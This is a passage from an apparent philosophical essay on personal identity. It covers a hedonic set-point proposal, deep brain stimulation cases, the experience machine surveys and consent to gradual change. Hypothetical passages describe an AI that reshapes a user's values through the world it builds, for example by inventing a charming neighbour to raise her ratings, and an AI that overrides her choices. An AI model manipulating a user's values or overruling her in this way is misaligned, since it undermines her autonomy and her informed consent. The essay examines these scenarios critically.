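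## Which changes do patients and the public count as a loss of self?

Any AI that advises Tomas by consulting a better-informed version of him risks changing what he cares about. The British philosopher David Pearce would leave people's values alone and change how good they feel. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020), he proposes raising everyone's hedonic set-point, the level of mood a person drifts back to after good or bad news. In his example, supporters of fifty football clubs can't all see their own club win, so their preferences can't all be satisfied. But if their set-points were higher, they could all feel wonderful, and still feel better on the days their club won. Pearce admits that he doesn't know exactly how to put this aim into a computer.

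Pearce gives some rough numbers in a later interview, Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*. Human feeling now runs from −10 to +10, and he imagines genetic engineering that would make it run from +70 to +100. The simplest way to get from one range to the other is

new feeling = 85 + 1.5 × old feeling.

Suppose a morning of bad prose feels like −4 to Ines and dinner with her sister feels like +6. After the change they would feel like 79 and 94. Every gap between two experiences grows by half, so her ranking of them stays the same. If caring about something were only a matter of where it ranked, Pearce would have shown that Ines's mood could rise without changing what she cares about.

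But people also act because they are in pain. A quarrel with her sister that used to feel like −6 to Ines would now feel like 76. It would rank as low as ever, but it wouldn't hurt. Whether she would still ring to apologise depends on whether she was moved by the ranking or by the hurt. Pearce expects dips in happiness to motivate people as pain does now. That may be right, but arithmetic can't establish it. The claim needs evidence about whether people whose mood has been raised go on caring about the same things.

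Pearce points to people with hyperthymia, who are exceptionally cheerful by temperament. They show that someone can be very happy and still have projects and attachments. But they have generally been cheerful all along, so they can't show what would happen to a person whose set-point rose at thirty. Pearce's preferred method, editing genes so that people start life with a higher set-point, can't show this either, because a child born that way has no earlier self to lose.

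Two of Pearce's other remarks suggest that how people feel is hard to separate from what they care about. He says that the happiest people tend to have the most desires, and that more pleasurable experiences seem more meaningful. If so, raising Ines's mood would probably give her new desires and make different things seem meaningful to her. Pearce says only that existing values could "for the most part" survive.

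### Turning up the current

Deep brain stimulation is a more direct test than temperament. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery under the collarbone, and doctors adjust the current. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and experimentally for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The current can change someone's mood in moments, without anyone changing their circumstances or trying to persuade them.

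Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man who had suffered for years from severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10. At 1 volt he rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8, and at 2 volts he rated them at 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety vanished. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

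They agreed on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day he asked for a higher setting so he could be a little happier over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, arguing that a person's mood needs room to rise and fall and that a person should be able to feel good events as good. The man gave in, went home, and after a while stopped coming for check-ups.

Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins published the case in 2012. They didn't think it was necessarily unethical to use stimulation to make people happier, but they thought nobody had shown that people would benefit, and the treatment is expensive and carries risks. They compared the stimulator to a heart pacemaker, whose settings patients don't choose. The comparison is weak, as Nautilus points out, because few patients understand heart rhythms but everyone knows a good deal about their own mood.

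The man's request does not show that the current made him want more current. Someone who has been anxious for years, and has just learned that one more volt would end it, could want that volt without any shift in preferences. Nobody recorded what else he cared about before and after. The ratings do show one difficulty for Pearce, who wants people to keep responding to events, but at a higher level. At 4 volts the man was already at the top of the scale, so no good news could have raised his score. Synofzik was worried about this, and an electrode that merely holds someone at 10 would not achieve what Pearce proposes.

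In an American case from 1986, a patient's feelings and attachments clearly changed together. Surgeons implanted an electrode in a middle-aged woman to treat chronic pain, and she could turn on the stimulation herself by pressing a button. She found it erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, repeatedly set off an irregular heartbeat, and wore an open sore into the finger she used. The case refutes the idea that one can always add pleasure to a life and leave the rest unchanged. It is a weaker objection to Pearce's proposal to raise the general level of mood, because her pleasure came in bursts, and only when she pressed the button. If she had felt bliss whatever she did, she would have had no reason to ignore her children to get it.

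The neurologist Helen Mayberg tries to remove suffering without adding pleasure. In 2003 she and the surgeon Andres Lozano began stimulating a small area near the base of the brain that appeared overactive in people with severe depression. Their first patient felt a sudden, great calm that stopped when they switched off the current. Lasting improvement came gradually over months and involved no euphoria. Mayberg says she brings patients from minus ten to zero, and that the rest is up to them. One woman, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated until Mayberg explained that she wouldn't. So the treatment may relieve someone's misery without determining what she lives for, which is close to what Pearce needs. But severe depression takes away people's interest in most things, so a patient who recovers will probably start caring about more than she did when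 she was ill.

Only one group of researchers seems to have asked about values directly. According to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, stimulation did not significantly alter what Parkinson's patients valued, as reflected in the activities they preferred. *Mood Response to Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* reports that stimulation did change mood in 24 such patients, who felt more positive, less anxious and less apathetic with the current on. Together, the two findings are encouraging for Pearce, but they come from separate studies, and a list of favourite activities is a rough measure of what someone values. Ines could still list "time with my sister" long after she had stopped caring whether her sister was happy.

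Stimulation can also raise mood so far that it disrupts judgement. Haq, Foote and colleagues describe a young woman who was stimulated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in much the same brain region as the man in Tübingen, and then had a manic episode. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses a man of sixty-two with Parkinson's who was constantly manic while his stimulator was on, and whose mania did not respond to medication. His doctors considered him incapable of informed consent while it was on. He still ended up with it on, and the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests he may have chosen this because he felt like himself with stimulation and alienated without it. As the paper points out, this is speculation, since it rests on her reading of the case rather than anything he said, and he may just have wanted to be able to move.

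Other patients have described their own experiences, and their accounts differ. Some feel like themselves with the current on and say they were not themselves while they were ill. Others say the treatment has made them strangers to themselves. If each patient's own sense of self is the test, the same operation restored some patients' identities and damaged others'.

### A repaired body and an unhappy marriage

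In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) followed 29 patients from before their operations until 18 to 24 months afterwards. The patients moved much better, their quality of life improved, and their thinking showed no significant change, but their social adjustment did not improve. In long interviews they described difficulties with themselves, their bodies, their families and their work. Conflict broke out in 17 of the 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working before surgery went back to their jobs. One often-quoted patient felt like an electric doll. According to *Losing Meaning*, others have reported feeling like a robot, acting more impulsively or losing their vitality.

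The operation changed these people's circumstances as well as their brains, so we can't conclude that the electrodes turned them into somebody else. A man who has depended on his wife for ten years can now go out alone, and neither of them knows what the marriage is for. Bostrom compared practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, and a long illness may hold a person's character in shape in the same way. The study also had no comparison group of couples living with Parkinson's without surgery, so we can't tell how many would have quarrelled anyway.

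Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, argue that ethicists have treated changes of personality and identity as an established effect of deep brain stimulation when they are not. They searched more than 1,535 articles. According to *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, only 12.5% of the first-hand studies provided significant evidence of such changes, and none of the eight that investigated them had a control group. Patients might therefore have changed because they got better or struggled to fit back into ordinary life, rather than because of the stimulation itself. Poorly supported claims may also frighten patients into refusing an operation that would help.

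More recent work has not filled the gap. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 77 papers published over ten years. Of these, 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, 10 were interview studies, and 2 contained quantitative data. Results from standard personality tests conflict. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2023), in *Corrigendum*, summarise one study that found some decrease in novelty-seeking after stimulation, one that found some increase, and two that found no change.

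*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* at first seems to show large effects. Seventeen Parkinson's patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, filled in a personality questionnaire about how the patient had changed, typically four years after starting treatment.

| Change reported | Patients (of 17) | Relatives (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Less extraverted | 12 | 13 |
| More neurotic | 11 | 14 |

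Relatives and patients broadly agreed, which makes it less likely that the patients imagined the changes. But 11 of the 17 patients (65%) also said they had become less conscientious, and so did 10 of 15 patients (67%) who had no electrodes and received their medication through a pump. The electrodes therefore probably weren't the main cause of this reported change. Parkinson's itself gets worse over the years, and all of the patients were judging their former selves from memory.

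Gilbert and colleagues' criticism therefore still holds, but it shows only that the evidence is poor, not that stimulation leaves people unchanged. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* concludes that changes in personality or identity are not the norm and are usually mild and temporary when they happen. Doctors can often deal with them by adjusting the settings, which is some evidence that the current contributes to the changes. If the illness were the only cause, adjusting the settings would be unlikely to help.

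### Devices that adjust themselves

A conventional stimulator follows the same programme until someone changes it, whereas an adaptive one measures the patient's brain activity and adjusts the current by itself. This makes it a small-scale version of an AI that keeps adjusting a person. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an adaptive system, made by Medtronic, for Parkinson's. It responds to brain signals associated with the disease's movement symptoms, so good results with it mean that patients move well. They are little evidence of whether a device could regulate someone's mood for years and leave their values intact.

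The nearest evidence comes from brain-computer interfaces, a broader class of devices. *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust*, a review of their use in the care of older people, found that 26% of the publications it covered discussed personhood or identity. In one interview study, long-term users tended to regard the device as part of their bodies, and their sense of identity suffered when it failed or was replaced. Other researchers observed that some users gradually came to rely on the device to make everyday decisions and regulate their emotions, and found it hard to stop. The review also cites an assessment that the evidence is too limited to attribute personality changes to the technology, since illness, medication and living conditions may matter more.

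The users who left their emotions to a device may be the best warning for Ines. Suppose an adaptive device kept her mood at a comfortable level after every quarrel with her sister. It would never need to alter her love for her sister, but people do much of what keeps a relationship going because they feel awful after a quarrel. If Ines no longer felt awful, she might make less effort, and her love might fade without any single adjustment having caused it.

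### How strangers and relatives judge

Patients report changes that happened to them, but psychologists have also asked other people which changes would make someone a different person. *The essential moral self* (2014), by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, describes five experiments on this question. In one, participants read about a patient who had lost a single faculty, such as his memories, his ability to recognise objects, his desires or his moral conscience, and judged whether he was still the same person. They thought that losing his conscience changed him most. In another, participants judged which traits would go with a soul that moved into a new body, and they chose moral traits over every other kind. They chose memories of other people fairly often, but memories of things like the journey to work less often.

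In all five experiments, moral traits mattered most, memory mattered noticeably less, and basic perception mattered about as little as physical appearance. Most people do not think in line with Parfit's threshold, which counts a memory of a teapot as equal to a memory of one's sister.

People may judge a stranger in a story differently from someone they love, so Strohminger and Nichols's next study, *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), surveyed 248 people who had a relative with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages conduct and sympathy early on, Alzheimer's disease typically begins with memory loss, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement. The relatives described how the patient had changed and whether the patient still seemed to be the same person underneath.

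Frontotemporal dementia had the greatest effect on whether patients seemed the same, followed by Alzheimer's and then amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed the symptoms together, moral change was the main factor. Memory loss had no measurable effect of its own, although many philosophers since John Locke have made memory central to identity. A sample of 248 could, however, miss a small effect. They also found that the apparent change of identity statistically accounted for the damage to the relationship between patient and relative. But they didn't follow the families over time, so the damaged relationship may instead have made relatives readier to see the patient as a different person.

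The moral changes in both studies were mostly losses, and the direction of a moral change affects whether people think someone is still the same person. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia used the story of a nineteenth-century railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull and reportedly became much nastier. Some participants read a version in which a kind man became cruel, and others read one in which a cruel man became kind. Participants were more inclined to say that the man who became cruel was no longer the same person, although the change was of similar size in both versions.

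These findings suggest how people would judge Ines at eighty. Most people would call her serenity an improvement, and her gardening and boredom with fiction only changes of taste. Few of her original psychological links remain, but many observers would probably say she was still Ines as long as she was kind. They might hesitate over her lost interest in her sister, because indifference to family looks like a moral failing. An AI that aimed to keep the public's approval could therefore let her lose most of her memories, provided it preserved the way she treats people.

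The same findings partly support Pearce, because ordinary people may care less about how happy Ines is than about whether others can still rely on her. They would probably accept a much happier Ines as the same person if she still treated others well. They would be less likely to do so if she had lost interest in her family, as the patient with the button did.

### What a judgement can settle

None of this shows that a kind man who turns cruel has ceased to exist. The relatives of dementia patients seem to use "not the same person" in its everyday sense. They keep visiting, and a woman whose husband no longer seems himself doesn't consider herself a widow. The experiments mostly concern narrative identity, even where the questions mention being the same person.

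Tobia's result gives a further reason not to infer numerical identity from these answers. Suppose the cruel man who becomes kind and the kind man who becomes cruel keep the same number of memories, intentions and traits. Under a theory that counts these links, or one that follows the living body, either both men survive or neither does. Someone could insist that moral decline ends a person and moral improvement does not, but then a man's survival would depend on whether his new character was an improvement. If Tomas lost his faith, his parish would call it a decline and his brother might call it progress, but whether he still existed could not depend on which of them was judging.

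The case for listening to the public is stronger for narrative identity, because that identity partly consists of what a person means to the people around them. But the public might still be biased. If people assume that everyone is good underneath, they will see a change for the better as the real person emerging and a change for the worse as damage. That would make them easy to reassure. If Ines's AI removed her impatience, her friends might say that she had finally become herself, even though her impatience had helped make her funny.

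### Expecting to stay the same

Before Ines agreed to live in a tailored world, she would have to judge how she might change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson report six studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some people how much their personality, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected them to change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered.

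The error may also cost people money. Participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago now.

The main weakness is that the researchers didn't follow anyone for ten years. Forty-year-olds might misremember how much they have changed, in which case thirty-year-olds' forecasts might be right. Quoidbach and colleagues addressed this partly by comparing their figures with personality changes measured in earlier research. The comparison suggested that at least some of the error lay in the predictions. They also asked about things people should remember well, such as their favourite food or best friend, and found the same gap.

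Another criticism is that people can predict no change in a score even when they are sure it will change. Suppose Ines rates her patience at 4 out of 7 and is sure that in ten years it will be either 3 or 5, with equal chances. If she has to name one number, her best guess is 4, so she predicts no change, but in ten years she will look back and report a change of one point. People who reasoned perfectly could therefore show a gap between predicted and remembered change without being under an illusion. This criticism works against questions that ask for a future score, but it is weaker against the questions about favourites, where people could say that their favourite would change without saying what would replace it.

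The illusion may be smaller than the headline suggests, but people seem to underestimate how much their tastes will change. At thirty, Ines might accept a tailored world because she can't imagine becoming a gardener, and treat fifty years of change as a remote risk. She would probably also have underestimated how much her tastes would change in an ordinary life. If she sealed a record of her predictions and opened it every ten years, she would see how wrong she had been, but not how much of the error was due to the AI.

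## Does it matter who does the shaping?

Suppose an ordinary life would have changed Ines as much from who she was at thirty as her tailored world did. The amount of change would then be no reason to object to the tailored world, but someone might still object that an AI chose how she changed. In an ordinary life, that would have depended partly on Ines, her sister and luck.

### Nozick's tank

Philosophers mostly use Nozick's experience machine to ask whether anything matters besides how a life feels, but *The Experience Machine* (Nozick 1974) also gives a reason for staying out that concerns identity. The customer floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain, while neuropsychologists make her think and feel that she is writing a great novel. Nozick says that people want to be a certain sort of person, and that someone who has been in the tank for a long time isn't any sort of person. There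 is no fact about whether she is brave, kind or witty. He calls such a person an "indeterminate blob" and describes plugging in as "a kind of suicide".

Nozick's claim seems wrong on Ines's first day in the tank. A brave woman is still brave while she is asleep, because she would act bravely if she woke up to a fire. The claim is more plausible after many years, if the machine has supplied her decisions as well as her surroundings. We could check whether it has by running the same programme for somebody else. If Tomas also experiences deciding to rewrite chapter four, at the same moment and for the same reasons as Ines, the decision came from the programme and isn't evidence of what either of them is like.

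Nozick then adds a transformation machine, which would turn us into whatever sort of person we wished to be, "compatible with our staying us". A customer could make herself brave and witty before getting into the tank, but Nozick is sure that nobody would. He also adds a result machine, which would bring about in the real world whatever she would have achieved there. She could now have the experiences, the character and the results, yet he still expects her to stay out of the tank. He is most disturbed that the machines would be living our lives for us, when we want to live them ourselves, in contact with reality.

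The condition that we stay ourselves may be hard to meet. Christopher Belshaw points out that most of us are nothing special, so we would find it odd to start rivalling Proust. To stop us noticing, the machine would have to alter our memories and our opinion of ourselves quite severely, and he doubts that we would survive it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* replies that Nozick's story takes survival for granted, so anyone who worries about it is failing to imagine the case as described. That is fair if we only want to test hedonism, but someone building a tailored world can't just stipulate that the person survives. If Ines's bad first draft became a masterpiece overnight, she would get suspicious unless the AI changed what she thought of her own talent.

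### Do people really refuse?

Nozick relied on his readers' reactions rather than a survey. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave 79 students the original scenario, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. He divided them into three equal groups and gave each a different account of life outside.

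| Real life outside the machine | Chose to leave |
|---|---|
| No description | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The prison result is unsurprising, since few people value reality enough to choose prison over the machine. The Monaco result is more interesting because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. When he told students that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% wanted to stay in the machine. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also mentions aversion to risk and points to people who already find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. The student groups were so small that three students changing their answers would have moved any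 figure in the table by more than 12 points.

Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. In his scenario a stranger, Boris, learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. He enjoyed the machine half much more. He must now choose the machine or reality for good, and will forget having chosen. About 55% of students thought he should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine.

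Not all of that gap comes from status quo bias. In a later talk, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides a shift of 40 points into three parts:

- 16 points came from removing distractions in Nozick's story, such as worries that the machine might break down.
- 12 points came from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself.
- 12 points came from splitting the stranger's past equally between machine and reality.

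The last part is the clearest measure of status quo bias, though choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias. On these figures, the bias could explain between 12 and 24 percentage points of the 84% who refused. But even the last part is uncertain. In a 2011 run, 60% chose the machine when the past was evenly split and 48% when it wasn't, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The same comparison seems to have shown no reliable difference in the run that Weijers published.

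Some of what looks like bias may be loyalty. De Brigard's students would have had to leave everyone they knew, and *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) reports Basil Smith's view that it is rational to hold on to people and places one values. To test this, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that simulated improved versions of their friends, and 42% said yes. When he told another 101 people that their real friends and family had all entered machines of their own, 68% said yes. By this measure, Ines's attachment to her sister might do more to keep her out of a tailored world than any attachment to reality in general.

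Reality still matters to most people. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) rewrote the Boris case so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia calls the survey badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people for their reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The most likely reading of all these surveys is that most people want both reality and pleasure, and many will give up reality for enough pleasure.

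None of the surveys asked what sort of person Boris would be after thirty years in the machine, but one change of wording comes close. In 2011 Weijers told students that people in the machine still made their own decisions, while in the published run he told students that it only felt that way. Support for the machine, in the version with the evenly split past, fell from 60% to 55%. The two runs used different students in different years, and the drop could easily be chance, but the students don't seem to have cared very much whether Boris's decisions would be real.

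### Acting in a virtual world

If Nozick is right, they should have cared. When he returned to the machine in 1989, he thought that a person in it would make no choices, and certainly no free ones. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers replies that this may be true of a machine that plays a fixed programme, but not of virtual worlds in general, where the user's actions change what happens. Chalmers thinks that people can choose as freely there as anywhere else, and can build a meaningful life.

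This seems right, and it means Ines is not a blob. If we put Tomas in her garden, he would pray among the beans and let the roses die. What happens in her world depends on what she is like, so it can show that she is patient or brave.

Ines can show courage in a simulated world even when nothing is at stake. Suppose a neighbour's house catches fire and she runs in to save him. The AI would never let her burn, and the neighbour may feel nothing, but she doesn't know this, so she is brave. If she knew that she was safe, running in would take no courage. Although forgetting that her world is simulated threatens her life story, as discussed earlier, it would in this respect help her to have a character.

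But an AI that can predict Ines can influence what she does by choosing what happens to her. To make her patient, it can give her slow-growing plants and no deadlines. She becomes patient even though she makes every choice herself. Tomas would make different choices, so the AI would give him different plants or a different setting. If every user ends up as a contented gardener, their choices have determined only how they got there. Chalmers's reply shows that Ines can have a definite character in a virtual world, but not that she has much say in what that character is.

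### Working towards new values

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard gives an account of what having a say might involve, describing people who try to acquire a value they don't yet have. A student who finds symphonies boring takes a class in classical music because she wants to love it. She can't give the full reason for listening, because only someone who already loves the music could. She acts on a provisional reason, a sense that there is something worth hearing, and she knows she grasps it poorly. Her grasp improves as she listens. If she comes to love the music, the love is her own, because she worked towards it.

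Callard's account also answers part of Paul's argument about choices that change the chooser. The student learns what the new value is while she is acquiring it, so she doesn't have to make a single uninformed choice.

Ines could come to love gardening in two ways. She might visit a gardener's universe, suspect that he knew something she didn't, and spend three wet springs losing seedlings as she tried to learn it. Or the AI might move in the charming neighbour and make every hour outdoors feel wonderful. She ends up loving gardens either way, but she worked towards it only in the first case. An AI that wants to please her has a reason to prefer the second way, because it is quicker and more comfortable for her.

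In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger argues that people create their identities as well as discover them, and that doing this well takes skill. She worries that people who always let an AI find their music, careers and political candidates might forget how to find them on their own. She agrees with existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre that people must take responsibility for who they become, so she regards blindly following an AI as a moral failure as well as a risk.

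Leuenberger also worries that an AI could fix people's identities in place. If it shows people only what suits them, they never meet anything that might make them develop. Her example of such development is someone who moves to a city, is unhappy there, and takes up a new hobby as a result. The AI's profile of a person may also be wrong at first, and the person may gradually grow to fit it. If an AI mistook Ines for a gardener, for example, she could eventually become one.

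Leuenberger offers no evidence that people lose the skill, and some things people delegate may never have needed much of it. She accepts that a recommender could in theory broaden its users' horizons. Ines's AI could send her to a city she would hate, but the AI would still be making the choice, and Ines would get no practice in choosing for herself.

Some technology may make people better at shaping themselves. In *Self-building technologies*, Kammerer (2020) imagines Professor Truffle, who sincerely believes in racial equality but can't stop himself marking Black students' essays more harshly. He chooses to install software that hides who wrote each essay and warns him about his own wording. His biases remain, but they have fewer chances to affect what he does. Kammerer thinks that a self needs some coherence, some accurate knowledge of itself, and some control over its behaviour. By that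 standard, the software makes Truffle more of a self, because it brings his conduct into line with his convictions.

Truffle lets a machine do work that he could not do unaided, so delegation can't be bad in every case. He chose the tool to serve a conviction he already had, and he can remove the tool. If Ines asked her AI to hide the garden until noon so that she could write, she would be using the AI as Truffle uses his software, but the neighbour serves no purpose that she already had.

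### Upbringing and falling in love

If people's values were their own only when they had worked towards them, hardly anybody would have many values of their own. Suppose Ines loves fiction because her father read to her every night. At four, she didn't aspire to love it, and nobody asked her whether she wanted to. Her parents also picked her language, her school and most of the people she spent time with when she was young. Yet her wish to write a novel is as much her own as anything about her.

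Falling in love is even less like taking a class, because it happens to people, sometimes against their plans, and can change what they care about within weeks. Someone who had to work at it for years might reasonably wonder whether it was love.

A defender of Callard can say that aspiration is one way of making a value one's own, that there may be others, and that falling for something is followed by a good deal of work. People learn to live with whoever they fell for, and Ines had to learn to write. Leuenberger can say something similar, since existentialists accept that people start from facts they never chose, but think that people choose what to make of those facts. These replies are reasonable, but they also help the AI's case. Even if Ines fell for gardening because of a trick, she may then have spent forty years learning to do it well, and put a great deal of her own work into it.

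So neither effort nor choice separates the AI from a father with a storybook, but three other differences may. First, Ines also had teachers, a sister and friends who wanted different things for her, and no single person controlled what she saw. In her tailored world, the AI can supply every influence, including the ones that appear to disagree. Second, she could leave her family's home and compare their values with other people's. Third, someone she fell in love with would have had a life of his own and could have turned her down, whereas the AI can design the neighbour so that he never does.

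Another test is whether she would keep the value if she learned where it came from. If Ines found out that her father had secretly hoped to raise a novelist, she would probably laugh and carry on writing. If she found out in her second year of gardening that the AI had invented the neighbour to raise her ratings, she might well give up gardening. This test seems to capture what is wrong with inventing the neighbour, but it works only early on, because at eighty she might laugh about that too.

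### Saying yes one step at a time

An obvious remedy is for the AI to ask. Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a change in herself, and she can give it before the change or after it. Suppose that Ines knows her world is simulated, and that the AI changes nothing important without her agreement. Over the years she agrees to the following:

1. At thirty-one, she lets a neighbour show her his garden on Sundays, once she has finished writing.
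2. At thirty-six, she takes over one of his flower beds and writes four mornings a week instead of five.
3. At forty-three, she puts the novel away for the summer, because the book is going badly and the garden needs her.
4. At fifty-two, she tells the AI to stop reminding her about the book.
5. At sixty, she and her sister have run out of things to say, so she rings once a month instead of once a week.
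6. At seventy, she stops ringing and keeps the photographs.

The AI never lies to the woman it asks, and each time she is happy to agree. But Ines at thirty would have refused if it had described the woman of eighty and asked whether she wanted to become her. The AI only ever asked her to compare the next step with her life at the time, and by fifty-two she had so little interest in the book that the reminders were only a nuisance.

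So approval at every step doesn't add up to approval of the whole, because approval, like strong connectedness, doesn't carry along the chain. Nozick's 1974 machine has the same weakness, even though customers come out every two years and have ten minutes or ten hours to choose their next two years of experiences. In fifty years Ines would make 25 such choices, the first as the woman who walked in and the other 24 after the programme had been working on her.

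Status quo bias makes this worse. At first it helps Ines refuse, because her ordinary life is the one she knows, but after each change the new arrangement becomes familiar and the bias favours that instead. In the psychologist Joshua Greene's version of Nozick's story, you wake in a white room and learn that your whole life is a programme, which the company interrupts every ten years to check that you are satisfied. You have already chosen to continue three times, though you don't remember doing so. Those three approvals are poor evidence that the original customer would have liked the result, because each came from someone whose friends and projects were all inside the programme.

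A short story by Eric Schwitzgebel, which Kammerer summarises, shows who might profit from shaping a person's experiences. A company rents artificial eyes to a blind girl at a low price, and in return her parents let it control a little of what she sees. At first the company only makes its partners' logos stand out. Each update adds something, until the company has far too much power over her, even though her parents could have read and accepted every update.

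Asking for consent only beforehand has different problems. At thirty, Ines doesn't know what it is like to love a garden, and she probably underestimates how much she will change anyway. If she refuses, her refusal also binds the woman of sixty who would like to plant roses. An earlier self's refusal can't always be decisive, because children could then rule out most of what they would later choose as adults.

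Approval afterwards is the weakest of the three, because the change can produce it, as Arneson's pill does. A false belief about a past choice may be enough to produce it too. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many didn't notice, and when they chose again later, they were more likely to pick the face they wrongly believed they had chosen. A preference between two strangers' faces is slight, and a false memory might not change a deep preference so easily. Still, an AI that told Ines she had asked for the garden herself might make her fonder of it.

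The AI could do better by asking Ines about the whole series of changes as well as the next one. When it first suggests the Sunday visits, it could tell her that it expects her to give up writing by fifty-two and lose touch with her sister by seventy. She could then refuse, or visit the garden on condition that the AI helps her protect the book. She needs to hear this forecast while she still cares about what she stands to lose, because at sixty it would hardly trouble her.

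Even that wouldn't always make her approval sufficient, because she may not believe the forecast or may be unable to imagine it. But it would give the woman with the most to lose a chance to object, which none of the six requests did.

### May anyone overrule her?

Suppose Ines hears the forecast and says yes anyway. Liberals usually agree with John Stuart Mill that we may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not to protect her from herself. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. The boy treats his older self rather as he might treat a stranger, and Parfit thinks what he does to that older self may be morally wrong as well as foolish.

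In 2023 the doctor and philosopher Dominic Wilkinson turned this into a principle for medicine, which he calls identity-relative paternalism. He had in mind patients who refuse treatment and will suffer for it later. If someone's links to her later self are weak enough, harm to that later self counts to some extent as harm to another person. We may then stop her from doing to her later self what we could justifiably stop her from doing to somebody else.

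Ines at thirty has so few links to herself at eighty that the principle would apply to her if it applies to anyone. Suppose she agrees at thirty to forget that her world is simulated and to give up any way out. She would be confining a woman who is nearly a stranger to her. She couldn't consent to that for a stranger, so on Wilkinson's view her consent at thirty doesn't settle the matter.

The principle is less useful against the garden, because it protects later selves from earlier ones and the woman of eighty has no complaint. The novelist loses something, but she agreed to it. It is also hard to say that stopping Ines would have done the gardener any good. If the gardener really is someone else, she exists only because Ines entered the tailored world, and a different old woman would have existed had we stopped her. Wilkinson considers this kind of objection, and can answer that the links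 come in degrees and that Ines has not literally become another person. But to the extent that this answer weakens the claim that the gardener is someone else, it also weakens the reason for treating harm to her as harm to others.

The most common worry about such a principle is that it allows too much interference. Almost everybody is only weakly connected to the person they will be in fifty years, so smoking, climbing mountains, skipping pension payments and training for a dying trade could all become offences against a third party. The young would face the most interference, since they have the most years ahead and will probably change the most.

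Wilkinson accepts that his principle won't always justify stepping in. We don't prevent every harm that people do to one another, because some harms are slight and some remedies are worse than the harm. We let parents take jobs that bore their children, for example. So the principle doesn't ban mountaineering outright, but someone still has to judge how weak the links are and how bad the harm would be.

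In a tailored world that judge might be the AI, since nobody else would know enough about Ines. It could refuse to let her write on the grounds that the woman she becomes at eighty would rather have spent those years outdoors. It would then be overruling Ines for the sake of someone it was still shaping.

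## Can the preservation of identity be built in as a rule?

If the AI can overrule Ines, someone has to limit what it may do to her. One way is to write the limit into its objective before she enters. Instead of simply making her as satisfied as possible, the AI would have to

maximise her total satisfaction, provided that *d*(Ines at time *t*, reference self) ≤ *L* at every *t*.

Here *d* is a distance between two selves, the reference self is the one the AI has to keep her close to, and *L* is the greatest distance allowed. Mathematicians call this constrained optimisation. The AI looks for the best plan among those that keep to the limit, and rejects any plan that breaks it, however much extra satisfaction that plan would bring.

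*Constructive Alignment* describes an AI that tries to increase a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change them. The paper leaves open how to measure that change, how much of it to allow and what to compare the person with.

### What the distance would have to measure

Each theory of identity gives a different distance. The table applies the theories to Ines's living body, using the earlier invented figures, in which each year she loses a tenth of her links to any given day.

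| View of identity | What the distance counts | Ines at eighty |
|---|---|---|
| Biological approach | Whether the same organism is still alive | 0 |
| Psychological continuity | The largest loss of links from one day to the next | Under 1 in 1,000 |
| Psychological connectedness | Direct links to the starting self that have gone | About 995 in 1,000 |
| Narrative theory | How much of her life she can't fit into her own story | No agreed unit |
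| Further fact | Something nobody can detect | Unknown |

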